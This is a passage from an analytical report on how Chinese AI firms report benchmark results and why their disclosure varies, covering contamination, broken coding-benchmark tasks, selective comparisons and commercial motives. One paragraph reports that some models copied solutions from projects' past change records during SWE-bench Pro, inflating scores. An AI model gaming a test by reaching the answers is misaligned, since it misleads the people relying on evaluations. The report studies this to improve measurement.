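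OpenAI also found contamination. It had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns to test what they had memorized about each task. All three could reproduce details of some original fixes or task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task from the task's ID number alone. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, equivalent to about six points on the benchmark.

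None of the three models was Chinese, so the audit isn't direct evidence about the nine companies. But the tasks and their solutions are in public code collections that many developers use for training, so the Chinese models were probably trained on some of them. Outsiders could check many of these models by downloading their weights and testing them in the same way.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It later withdrew this advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks were broken too. Of the 731 tasks in the public set, software agents working with a researcher identified 200 as broken, and human engineers identified 249. Some tests were strict enough to reject good solutions and others loose enough to accept incomplete ones, so the errors can lower or raise a score.

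Tencent's page lists 57.9% for Hy3 on SWE-bench Pro, and traeai lists 59.5% for Meituan's LongCat-2.0. The gap is about 12 tasks, while about 220 of the benchmark's tasks may be broken. Even if none were broken, chance could easily produce a gap this small, so these scores give no good reason to prefer either model for programming.

Some models also find the answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The industry blog Hyrax (2026) describes a similar finding by Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models. When Cursor blocked access to these records and restricted internet use, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

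This is different from contamination, because the model doesn't need to have seen the answer in training. The 14-point drop is almost nine times the gap between Hy3 and LongCat-2.0, so a developer that quotes a SWE-bench Pro score should also say whether the model could look up past changes or search the web. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes tests that use the same setup for every model. This makes comparisons fairer but can't fix the broken tasks.

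Tencent's page also lists a score of 28 for Hy3 on DeepSWE, far below its scores on the other two coding tests. It is unclear whether Tencent measured this score itself. K3, a much larger model, scored 67.3 on DeepSWE's official leaderboard. Customers who saw only Hy3's 78% on SWE-bench Verified would have a much more favorable impression of its programming ability.

### Choosing the tests and the rivals

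A company can mislead readers with accurate scores by reporting only the tests on which its model does well. Readers can rarely prove that a company has done this, because they would need to know which tests it ran and left out, but they can check whether it published any results that made its model look worse.

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted the results in Moonshot's table of 35 tests for K3. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 tests, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot could have claimed that K3 was better than Sol because it won more than half the tests against it, but Moonshot wrote that K3 was behind both Fable 5 and Sol overall and that users would notice the difference.

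Counting wins can still exaggerate small differences, because a narrow win counts as much as a large one. For example, K3 beat Fable 5 by 34.8 to 34.7 on SpreadsheetBench 2, while Fable 5 won by 53.3 to 43.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions.

A company can also make its model look better by testing rivals badly, for example with a poor harness or low reasoning effort. Readers can check Moonshot's footnotes for this. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, Moonshot used each rival's best score across several harnesses, which favours the rivals.

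Moonshot's comparison with Fable 5 is harder to interpret. Moonshot disclosed that, under one harness, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 answered some requests that Fable 5 refused because of its usage policy. Some of the results for Fable 5 are therefore partly based on Opus 4.8's answers. This is a fair way to measure what a customer would receive, but it may underestimate what Fable 5 can do.

Moonshot tested K3 with two harnesses on its own coding benchmark, but tested each rival with only one. It doesn't explain in the footnote how it combined K3's results. If it reported the better one, K3 had a small advantage from luck alone, because the better of two noisy results tends to be higher than a single result.

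### Tencent's blind test and Moonshot's private benchmarks

If models may have seen the public tests, a developer can write new ones. This reduces contamination, but outsiders can no longer repeat the measurement.

Tencent argued in its model card for Hy3 that public benchmarks don't fully show how well a model performs. It asked 270 experts to compare models on tasks from their own work, without telling them which model had written each answer. Hy3 scored an average of 2.67 out of 4, and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 scored 2.51. Tencent reported that Hy3's lead was largest in building the visible parts of websites, managing data and storage, and automating software releases.

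Testing a model on tasks from experts' recent work is sensible, because those tasks are unlikely to be in the training data and the experts can judge whether an answer would be useful. But the card omits the number of tasks, the meaning of each score and how much the ratings varied, so readers can't tell whether a lead of 0.16 is meaningful.

Suppose each expert rated both models on one separate task, and the differences between the two ratings had a standard deviation of 1 point. The standard error would be 1/√270, or about 0.06, and two equally good models would produce a gap this large about one time in 100. If the experts instead shared 50 tasks, and the differences depended mostly on the task, the standard error would be about 0.14, and chance would produce such a gap about one time in four.

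Tencent also chose GLM-5.1 as the rival, and a win over that model doesn't show how Hy3 compares with models from DeepSeek or Moonshot. Tencent's later comparison for Hy4 preview was more detailed, but its own staff were the judges, and Tencent had built some of the training data around its employees' work, so Hy4 preview might do better on these tasks than on similar ones from another company.

Tencent could publish the rating instructions, the individual ratings without the experts' names, and a sample of tasks with both models' answers, so that other people could check the test and rate the same answers themselves. If the tasks contain confidential material, Tencent could instead have an outside organisation recruit the experts and supervise the test.

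Moonshot has several in-house benchmarks. The table shows its results for three of them.

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code Bench 2.0 | 72.9 | 76.9 | 64.8 | 64.2 |
| DECK-Bench | 73.5 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 68.6 |
| PerceptionBench | 58.5 | 57.2 | 59.7 | – |

K3 didn't come first on any of the three, which is some evidence that Moonshot didn't design them to favor its model. A milder bias is still possible. Moonshot based its internal tests of office work on patterns it had seen in people's use of AI agents, and if it used the same patterns to train K3, the model would have had training on similar tasks that its rivals lacked.

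Publishing all the tasks would let others check Moonshot's scores, but developers could then train future models on the tasks. Moonshot would do better to publish a sample and the grading software, and give the rest to an independent tester such as CAISI or Artificial Analysis. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the full set, a short code computed from the tasks that would come out different if anyone altered them. If the tasks became public later, readers could recompute the hash to confirm that Moonshot hadn't replaced the difficult ones.

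### Claimed ranks and an independent index

An independent index can also test a company's claims about its rank among open-weight models, provided that all the scores come from the same version of the index. Artificial Analysis runs nine tests itself and combines them in its Intelligence Index, which was at version 5.0.1 on 17 November 2026. The table shows the ranks among the open-weight models in its comparison.

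| Company | The company's own claim | Model on the index | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | K3 beat every model it tested except Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | K3.1 Pro | 46 | 1st |
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash was better than V4-Pro | V4.1 Flash, updated version | 33 | 2nd |
| Xiaomi | Unconfirmed | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 30 | Joint 5th |
| Ant | Unconfirmed | Ling 3.1 Flash | 30 | Joint 5th |
| Tencent | Hy4 was one of the world's leading open-source models | Not listed | – | – |
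| Baidu, ByteDance, Meituan, MiniMax | Unconfirmed | Not listed | – | – |

Moonshot's claim about K3 fits the index well, although the index lists the upgraded K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's table for K3 also included only one open-weight rival, GLM-5.2, which would not have been enough to support a claim that K3 was the best open-weight model.

WTOP News' *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise* (2026) reported that K3 also ranked first in users' votes for front-end coding on Arena (LMArena), where people compare answers from anonymous models. This was evidence that people liked the websites K3 built, but not that it was the best model for other work.

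The November comparison doesn't include V4-Pro, so DeepSeek's second place doesn't show whether V4.1-Flash was better than V4-Pro. Only three points separate second place from joint fifth, so the exact order of those models means little. Hy4 is probably missing because Tencent had announced it by 17 November but didn't release the weights until three days later.

These scores can't be compared with those from earlier editions of the index. In April, Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro shared first place among open-weight models with 54 points each. K3.1 Pro scored 46 in November, but on a different set of tests. *Chinese Frontier Model Benchmarks (Jun 2026)* (2026), an anonymous collection of scores, lists MiniMax's M3 at 55 in June, but that score can't be added to the November ranking for the same reason.

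The two startups rank above the two giants in the November table, but the index measures how good the models are, not how accurately their developers described them. The order can also change quickly, as Xiaomi's shared first place in April shows.

The evidence on accuracy consists of four pairs of scores, three for DeepSeek and one for Moonshot. Three pairs agree closely. The fourth doesn't, but its source is uncertain and the difference has a plausible innocent explanation. This is mild evidence that the two startups don't invent their scores. None of the six giants has a confirmed pair, so it is unknown how their accuracy compares with the startups'. An outsider could start checking the giants' scores by running Tencent's Hy3 on SWE-bench Verified, since Tencent has released the model's weights and named the coding tools it used.

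## Why do some giants publish more than some startups?

Ant and Xiaomi have published more about some of their models than MiniMax did about M2, which it released without a technical report. Ant disclosed the hourly prices of five kinds of chip and a list of unsolved defects, and Xiaomi wrote a preprint about MiMo-V2-Flash. Moonshot disclosed little about K3's training at launch, but it is a weaker example of a secretive startup because it described K2's training data in more detail than Ant or Xiaomi is confirmed to have given for any model. Meituan has released weights, but how much it has written about training is unconfirmed.

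Other companies don't fit the pattern of giants publishing more than startups. DeepSeek, a startup, has published detailed reports for years. Among the giants, ByteDance keeps its main Doubao models closed, Tencent described Hy4 preview in a short model card, and Baidu withheld the weights of ERNIE 5.1.

Companies also change how much they disclose. When Tencent released Hunyuan-A13B in mid-2025, it published a technical report that put the training data at 20 trillion tokens, including 250 billion from science, technology and mathematics. The Decoder's *Tencent's open source model Hunyuan-A13B combines fast and slow reasoning* lists the kinds of text Tencent named, such as mathematics textbooks, exams, logic puzzles and code from GitHub. Less than a year later, Tencent's model card for the Hy3 preview contained nothing about training data. MiniMax published a candid report on M1 but none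 on M2. The type of company alone can't explain these changes, because both companies stayed in the same business.

The companies have also used all four combinations of releasing or withholding weights and publishing or omitting a technical report:

| | Technical report published | No technical report confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights released | DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2, Ant's Ring-1T | MiniMax M2, Tencent's Hy4 preview |
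| Weights withheld | Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 | Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 |

Most of the proposed explanations are about weights, so they don't automatically explain why a company would also describe its data or its failures.

### How good is the evidence about motives?

Three of the best firsthand accounts come from the same trip. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, visited Chinese AI companies in spring 2026 with Matt White of the Linux Foundation and the China Chatbot newsletter's writer. They attended many of the same meetings, so their accounts don't independently confirm one another.

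China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* warns that the visitors' hosts were trying to make a good impression. It quotes an anonymous source in The Beijing News who called the visit a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas. White has an interest of his own as technology chief of the PyTorch Foundation, which supports open-source AI software.

Lambert asked the companies directly why they release their best models. He says in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that he still found it hard to work out how their wish to own their technology fits with their support for other developers.

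### The model is not the product

Lambert's explanation is that Meituan and Ant regard language models as central to their future products and want to control the technology themselves. They release a general-purpose model, get feedback from outside developers, and keep private the versions tuned for their own services. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) similarly says that once strong open reasoning models were available, Xiaomi and Meituan could afford to build their own and adapt them to their businesses, without depending on an outside supplier's prices.

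If this is right, a giant loses little by publishing. A rival that copied Meituan's language model would still have no couriers or restaurants. A startup has more to lose, because customers who can download its model may stop paying for access. Qian's *China's AI Landscape* supports this reasoning. It found from Chinese regulatory filings that the large companies mostly build AI for platforms and customers they already have, while startups, which lack such platforms, concentrate on general models or a few specialised fields.

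Ant and Xiaomi fit this explanation. ByteDance does not, since it earns most of its money from advertising but keeps its best models closed. Doubao is arguably a product in its own right, though, with 345 million monthly users by one count that China Chatbot cites. If so, the explanation would depend on whether a company competes through its model, rather than on where most of its income comes from. This version fits the cases better, but only because it was adjusted with those cases in mind.

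How a company makes money also helps explain what two of the startups publish. DeepSeek had about 300 employees in spring 2026, fewer than ten of them on the business side, according to White's *Eight Days in China*. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) found only one sales position among DeepSeek's 47 openings. Because a hedge fund backed it, DeepSeek could afford to give away its work. MiniMax earned about 70% of its revenue in 2024 and 2025 from consumer products such as its Talkie companion app and its Hailuo video service. It has released language models, which earn it less, but kept its video models closed.

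Moonshot is harder to explain because selling access to Kimi is a large part of its business. White reports that its annual recurring revenue passed $200 million in April 2026 and credits the growth to K2.5 and K2.6, both open-weight models. Publishing evidently didn't stop customers from paying. One reason may be licence terms like K3.1 Pro's rule for large resellers, which protect some of a company's revenue even if it publishes how the model works.

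### Open models can sell cloud computing

A company that rents out computers can profit from a free model if customers pay to run it. Tencent may have had this motive, since it announced the open release of the Hy3 preview together with its cloud prices, which started at about $0.18 per million input tokens and $0.59 per million output tokens (Tencent, 2026). But this is an inference from the prices. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said the release was meant to get feedback from users and the wider community, which would help improve the model before its official launch.

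If this explanation is right, companies with large cloud businesses should release the most. Tencent and Baidu partly fit, and so does Alibaba, which is outside the comparison. ByteDance does not fit, because it also rents computing power to other companies but releases less than expected. Ant and Xiaomi release models although neither is mainly a cloud provider.

The financial benefit of releasing a model is also uncertain. A permissive licence lets rival clouds host the same model, so Tencent's cloud can earn money by hosting DeepSeek's. A cloud provider gains from releasing its own model only if the release brings in customers it would not otherwise have had.

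The cloud motive is more useful for explaining what a document contains. To run a model, customers need installation instructions, a licence and hardware requirements, but they don't need to know where the training text came from. Tencent's cards for Hy3 and Hy4 preview likewise say more about how to run the models than about their training data.

### Reports attract researchers and build a reputation

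China Chatbot reports that a Moonshot researcher told visitors that without open source "no-one knows who we are". White heard much the same at other companies, where staff described open releases as a way to recruit people and gain credibility.

This should matter most to companies that started late. Willison (2025) quotes Lambert as saying that some of the Chinese companies with top-tier models began building them only after DeepSeek's breakthrough. Lambert named Meituan and Ant among the companies he expected to rise, although it's unclear from the quotation which companies started late. A phone maker or delivery company can't rely on its brand to persuade researchers that it does serious AI work. A detailed report is better evidence than an advertisement, because other researchers can judge it.

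Reports may be especially useful for hiring students. Wu and colleagues compared job advertisements at Chinese and American AI companies. Among advertisements that stated how much experience was required, the average was 3.4 years at Chinese companies and 5.5 at American ones. Campus recruitment made up nearly 20% of the Chinese companies' open engineering positions. Students read technical papers as part of their studies, so a good report can reach the people a company wants to hire. This last point is an inference, since the advertisements don't show why anyone applied.

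Ant, Xiaomi and Moonshot all fit this explanation. DeepSeek fits less well, because it kept publishing after it had become the most admired Chinese developer. MiniMax, a smaller company that also needed recognition, released M2 without a report.

Staff movements suggest that reports are not essential for hiring. An April 2026 item in DoNews' *字节Seed*, a page of Chinese news summaries, reported, based on unnamed sources, that more than 70 people had left ByteDance's Seed team within about a year and that 30 of them had joined Tencent to work on AI infrastructure. ByteDance lost them even though it was publishing a great deal of research. Pay and computing resources presumably matter too.

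### Baidu's changes of course

Baidu reversed its policy on releasing model weights at least twice without changing its main business. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had called open-source AI a "wealth trap", according to ChinaTechNews, and argued that only closed models were commercially viable.

DeepSeek's success changed the Baidu chief's position on open source. In February 2025, *Baidu Says to Open-Source Best Model Ernie 4.5 is its Answer* (Li, 2025) reported that he had learned from DeepSeek that open source could greatly speed up a model's adoption. He also wanted to make it easier for customers to try ERNIE 4.5. He gave these practical reasons but did not argue that open models were better in principle.

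Baidu was under commercial pressure at the time. It was the first of China's large technology companies to launch a chatbot modelled on ChatGPT, but ByteDance's and Moonshot's chatbots had overtaken Baidu's (Fortune, 2025). Baidu made its chatbot free and added DeepSeek's R1 to its search engine. On 30 June 2025 it released ten versions of ERNIE 4.5, ranging from 0.3 billion to 424 billion parameters (South China Morning Post, *Baidu the latest to join open-source movement with Ernie 4.5 models*, 2025).

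Baidu then became more selective about what it released. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes how one training run can produce a family of models with different numbers of layers and experts, but Baidu apparently did not release the weights. In May 2026 it launched ERNIE 5.1, a smaller model taken from that family, and again withheld the weights.

The Decoder's *Baidu's Ernie 5.1 cuts 94 percent of pre-training costs* argues that this made it impossible to verify the model's performance independently. That is a slight overstatement, because outsiders could still test the model through Baidu's service, and users' votes put it fourth on a public ranking of search models. But they couldn't count its parameters or confirm that the service was running the version Baidu had described. Baidu's claim that pretraining cost 6% as much as for comparable models was also easy to misread,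 because ERNIE 5.1 inherited most of its training from ERNIE 5.0, which had already used the expensive computing time.

In November 2026 Baidu released the weights of two ERNIE 5.5 Flash models. TechNode points out that the Apache licence covers only the Preview version, and the Base version has separate terms.

Competition explains the first release well, because Baidu was losing users and developers to its rivals, but it explains the closed models less well. Baidu might have felt less need for attention in May 2026, when ERNIE 5.1 was the highest-ranked Chinese model for search, but the preview version was only 13th on the ranking for text. Baidu may also be following the mixed strategy White saw at several companies, which release strong models to attract developers and charge for access to the best ones. The name "Flash" would fit this strategy, because it usually means a smaller, faster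 version, but Baidu's plans for a larger ERNIE 5.5 are unconfirmed.

Hugging Face connects Baidu's openness to its other products, including the Kunlun chip and PaddlePaddle, a software framework for building AI. Developers who adopt ERNIE may also use these products, which gives Baidu a good reason to release weights and code. But Baidu had the same chips and framework when it kept ERNIE 5.1 closed.

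### ByteDance publishes methods and keeps Doubao closed

Lambert calls ByteDance China's only closed frontier developer, but its research team, Seed, publishes a lot. White reports that the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning accepted 25 of Seed's papers. Seed also maintains the reinforcement learning package VeRL and developed the DAPO training method with researchers at Tsinghua University.

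Rivals use ByteDance's published work. MiniMax, for example, tested its own method against DAPO and found an unsuitable default setting in VeRL. ByteDance helped a competitor by publishing, but it also learned of a problem in its software. MiniMax still didn't have Doubao's weights, training data or users.

Hugging Face calls this selective open-sourcing. ByteDance releases valuable components, such as a code model and a set of test questions, while it competes through its apps. Research habits are the explanation that best fits this split. Researchers build careers on papers, and White found that many engineers consider open collaboration part of their professional identity. Commercial teams have different priorities. An engineer at Zhipu told White that its commercial staff were quietly resisting how much his team released.

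ByteDance has protected some of its researchers from such pressure. *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026) reports that the company set up a group, Seed Edge, in early 2025 to do long-term research without the usual targets and performance reviews. In October 2025 the group's researchers released Ouro, a model that runs text through the same layers repeatedly to get more computation from them.

ByteDance's leaders have explained why they oppose distillation more clearly than why they keep their flagship models closed. According to a DoNews summary, founder Zhang Yiming insists on proprietary models developed entirely in-house. "Proprietary" may mean that the models are closed, or only that ByteDance owns the technology. That account relies on unnamed sources, and ByteDance has made no confirmed public statement about why it withholds Doubao's weights. The most likely reason is that it doesn't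 need outside developers to make Doubao popular, but this is an inference.

Closed weights also protect a company from unwelcome research. DoNews reports that Seed researchers found a flaw in DeepSeek's models. The models' accuracy at finding information in long texts varied by up to 40 percentage points, depending on how the text lined up with the blocks in which the models compress it. Outsiders can study such faults closely because DeepSeek's weights are public, but DeepSeek's researchers can't examine Doubao in the same way.

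### Export controls and the choice of chips

Blankvoort suggests that American export controls encourage Chinese companies to hide what hardware they use, for example if the chips were smuggled. But a company that succeeds with cheaper or Chinese chips has a reason to advertise them, because doing so shows customers and the government that the controls haven't stopped it.

Some evidence supports the second effect. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports that Baidu trained its Qianfan-VL models on more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun chips and that Baidu described how it divided the work among them. Ant's cost savings and DeepSeek's test of V4's software on Huawei chips are also examples, although neither company named the chips it trained on.

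The evidence for concealment is weaker. Four developers disclosed using Nvidia's H800, but Nvidia made that chip for the Chinese market, so naming it wasn't an admission of smuggling. The training chips for all the 2026 models in this comparison are unconfirmed. The companies may have something to hide, or may simply not want rivals to know how much computing power they have.

Job advertisements can reveal hardware information that model reports leave out. Wu and colleagues found ByteDance advertisements for engineers who could optimise Nvidia chips, and others that favoured experience with Cambricon chips and Huawei's Ascend chips. Their best guess is that Chinese developers often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pretrain large ones. If so, few companies could report having successfully pretrained a large model on domestic chips.

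This explanation can account for gaps in the hardware details, but it doesn't predict a difference between giants and startups, since all nine companies face the same restrictions. Baidu has an extra motive to name domestic chips because it sells its own.

### Investors, listing rules and subsidies

A startup that wants to raise money has reasons to publish impressive scores and low costs, and to leave out failures. After it lists its shares, disclosure rules also require it to be careful with information that could move the share price. Its lawyers might then have to review a model report that revealed a serious defect or a planned product. This explanation is plausible but has no direct evidence, because none of the nine companies has confirmed that such rules shaped a report.

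The timing fits MiniMax, which released M2 without a report in 2025 and went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. But a small team could also have skipped the report for ordinary reasons, such as lack of time, and one company's timing is weak evidence.

Whether a giant is listed on a stock market doesn't predict how much it discloses. Xiaomi and Tencent are both listed, but Xiaomi wrote a preprint for MiMo-V2-Flash while Tencent relied on a model card for Hy4 preview. Ant and ByteDance are both unlisted, and Ant has published far more about its main models. DeepSeek published a long report on V4.1-Flash three months after its first outside funding round. That is some evidence that outside investment doesn't by itself reduce disclosure, although the investors had little time to change the company's habits.

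Government money may also influence how much companies publish. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that state support has played a substantial role in the development of open-weight models but is not the only reason for their success. Qian found that Shanghai's Xuhui District, for example, raised its reward for filing a model with regulators from 2 million yuan to 5 million between 2023 and 2025. A company can collect this reward without publishing a detailed report, so the subsidy encourages it to build and register models but not to explain them.

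### Copyright, distillation and silence about data

Disclosing data sources can invite lawsuits. Blankvoort points out that Western companies also hide their pretraining datasets to avoid a backlash. For Chinese companies, American accusations of distillation add another risk. White notes that in April 2026 a US House committee advanced a bill that would restrict foreign companies' use of American models for distillation.

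This explanation predicts that giants and startups alike will describe their training data vaguely, and mostly they have. Tencent's report on Hunyuan-A13B is a partial exception because it names textbooks and exams, which are often under copyright. Tencent's later silence about its data would fit growing legal pressure, but the company also began rebuilding its training systems in February 2026 and may have wanted to protect a new data recipe.

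A company that avoids distillation has a reason to say so. 邓 and 张 report that Zhu Wenjia, one of Seed's managers, said at a public event in December 2026 that Seed had discussed distillation and rejected it, although it was the easiest way to release a strong model within months. He expects models to do more of their reasoning in a form people can't read, which would make their output less useful for training other models. He also argued that adding trillions of distilled tokens hides whether a team's own pretraining worked, because the model improves quickly either way.

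These are good technical reasons, and Zhu admitted that the decision could cause ByteDance to fall behind. His statement also helps ByteDance's reputation while American officials are investigating other companies' methods. Outsiders can't verify the statement without details of Doubao's training data, so even a company that wants credit for its data practices may prefer to make a public promise rather than describe those practices in full.

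### Explanations that fit the same facts

There are almost as many possible explanations as companies, and several giants share the same characteristics. For example, Ant and Xiaomi both have other sources of income, and both wanted recognition for their AI research. Their reports can't show which mattered more.

| What the companies did | Explanations that fit | Evidence that could separate them |
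|---|---|---|
| Ant and Xiaomi published more than MiniMax did about M2 | The model isn't their main product; they need a reputation; reports help them hire | Whether they continue once they are well known, and whether they publish less if they start earning more from model access |
| DeepSeek kept publishing detailed reports | Hedge fund money; a research culture; its founder's preferences | Whether the reports change as investors gain influence or the sales team grows |
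| The 2026 reports name no training chips | Export controls; secrecy about computing power | Whether a company that trains only on domestic chips names them but still omits the total compute |
| Most companies say little about data | Copyright; distillation claims; protecting a recipe | Whether they at least name public datasets and their own teacher models, which carry less legal risk |

Internal records would be better evidence than further public statements. If a draft report contained the number of training tokens and the published version did not, comments on the draft might show whether a lawyer, a sales manager or a researcher removed it. White's conversation with the Zhipu engineer is the closest thing on record to such evidence, and it concerns a company outside the nine.
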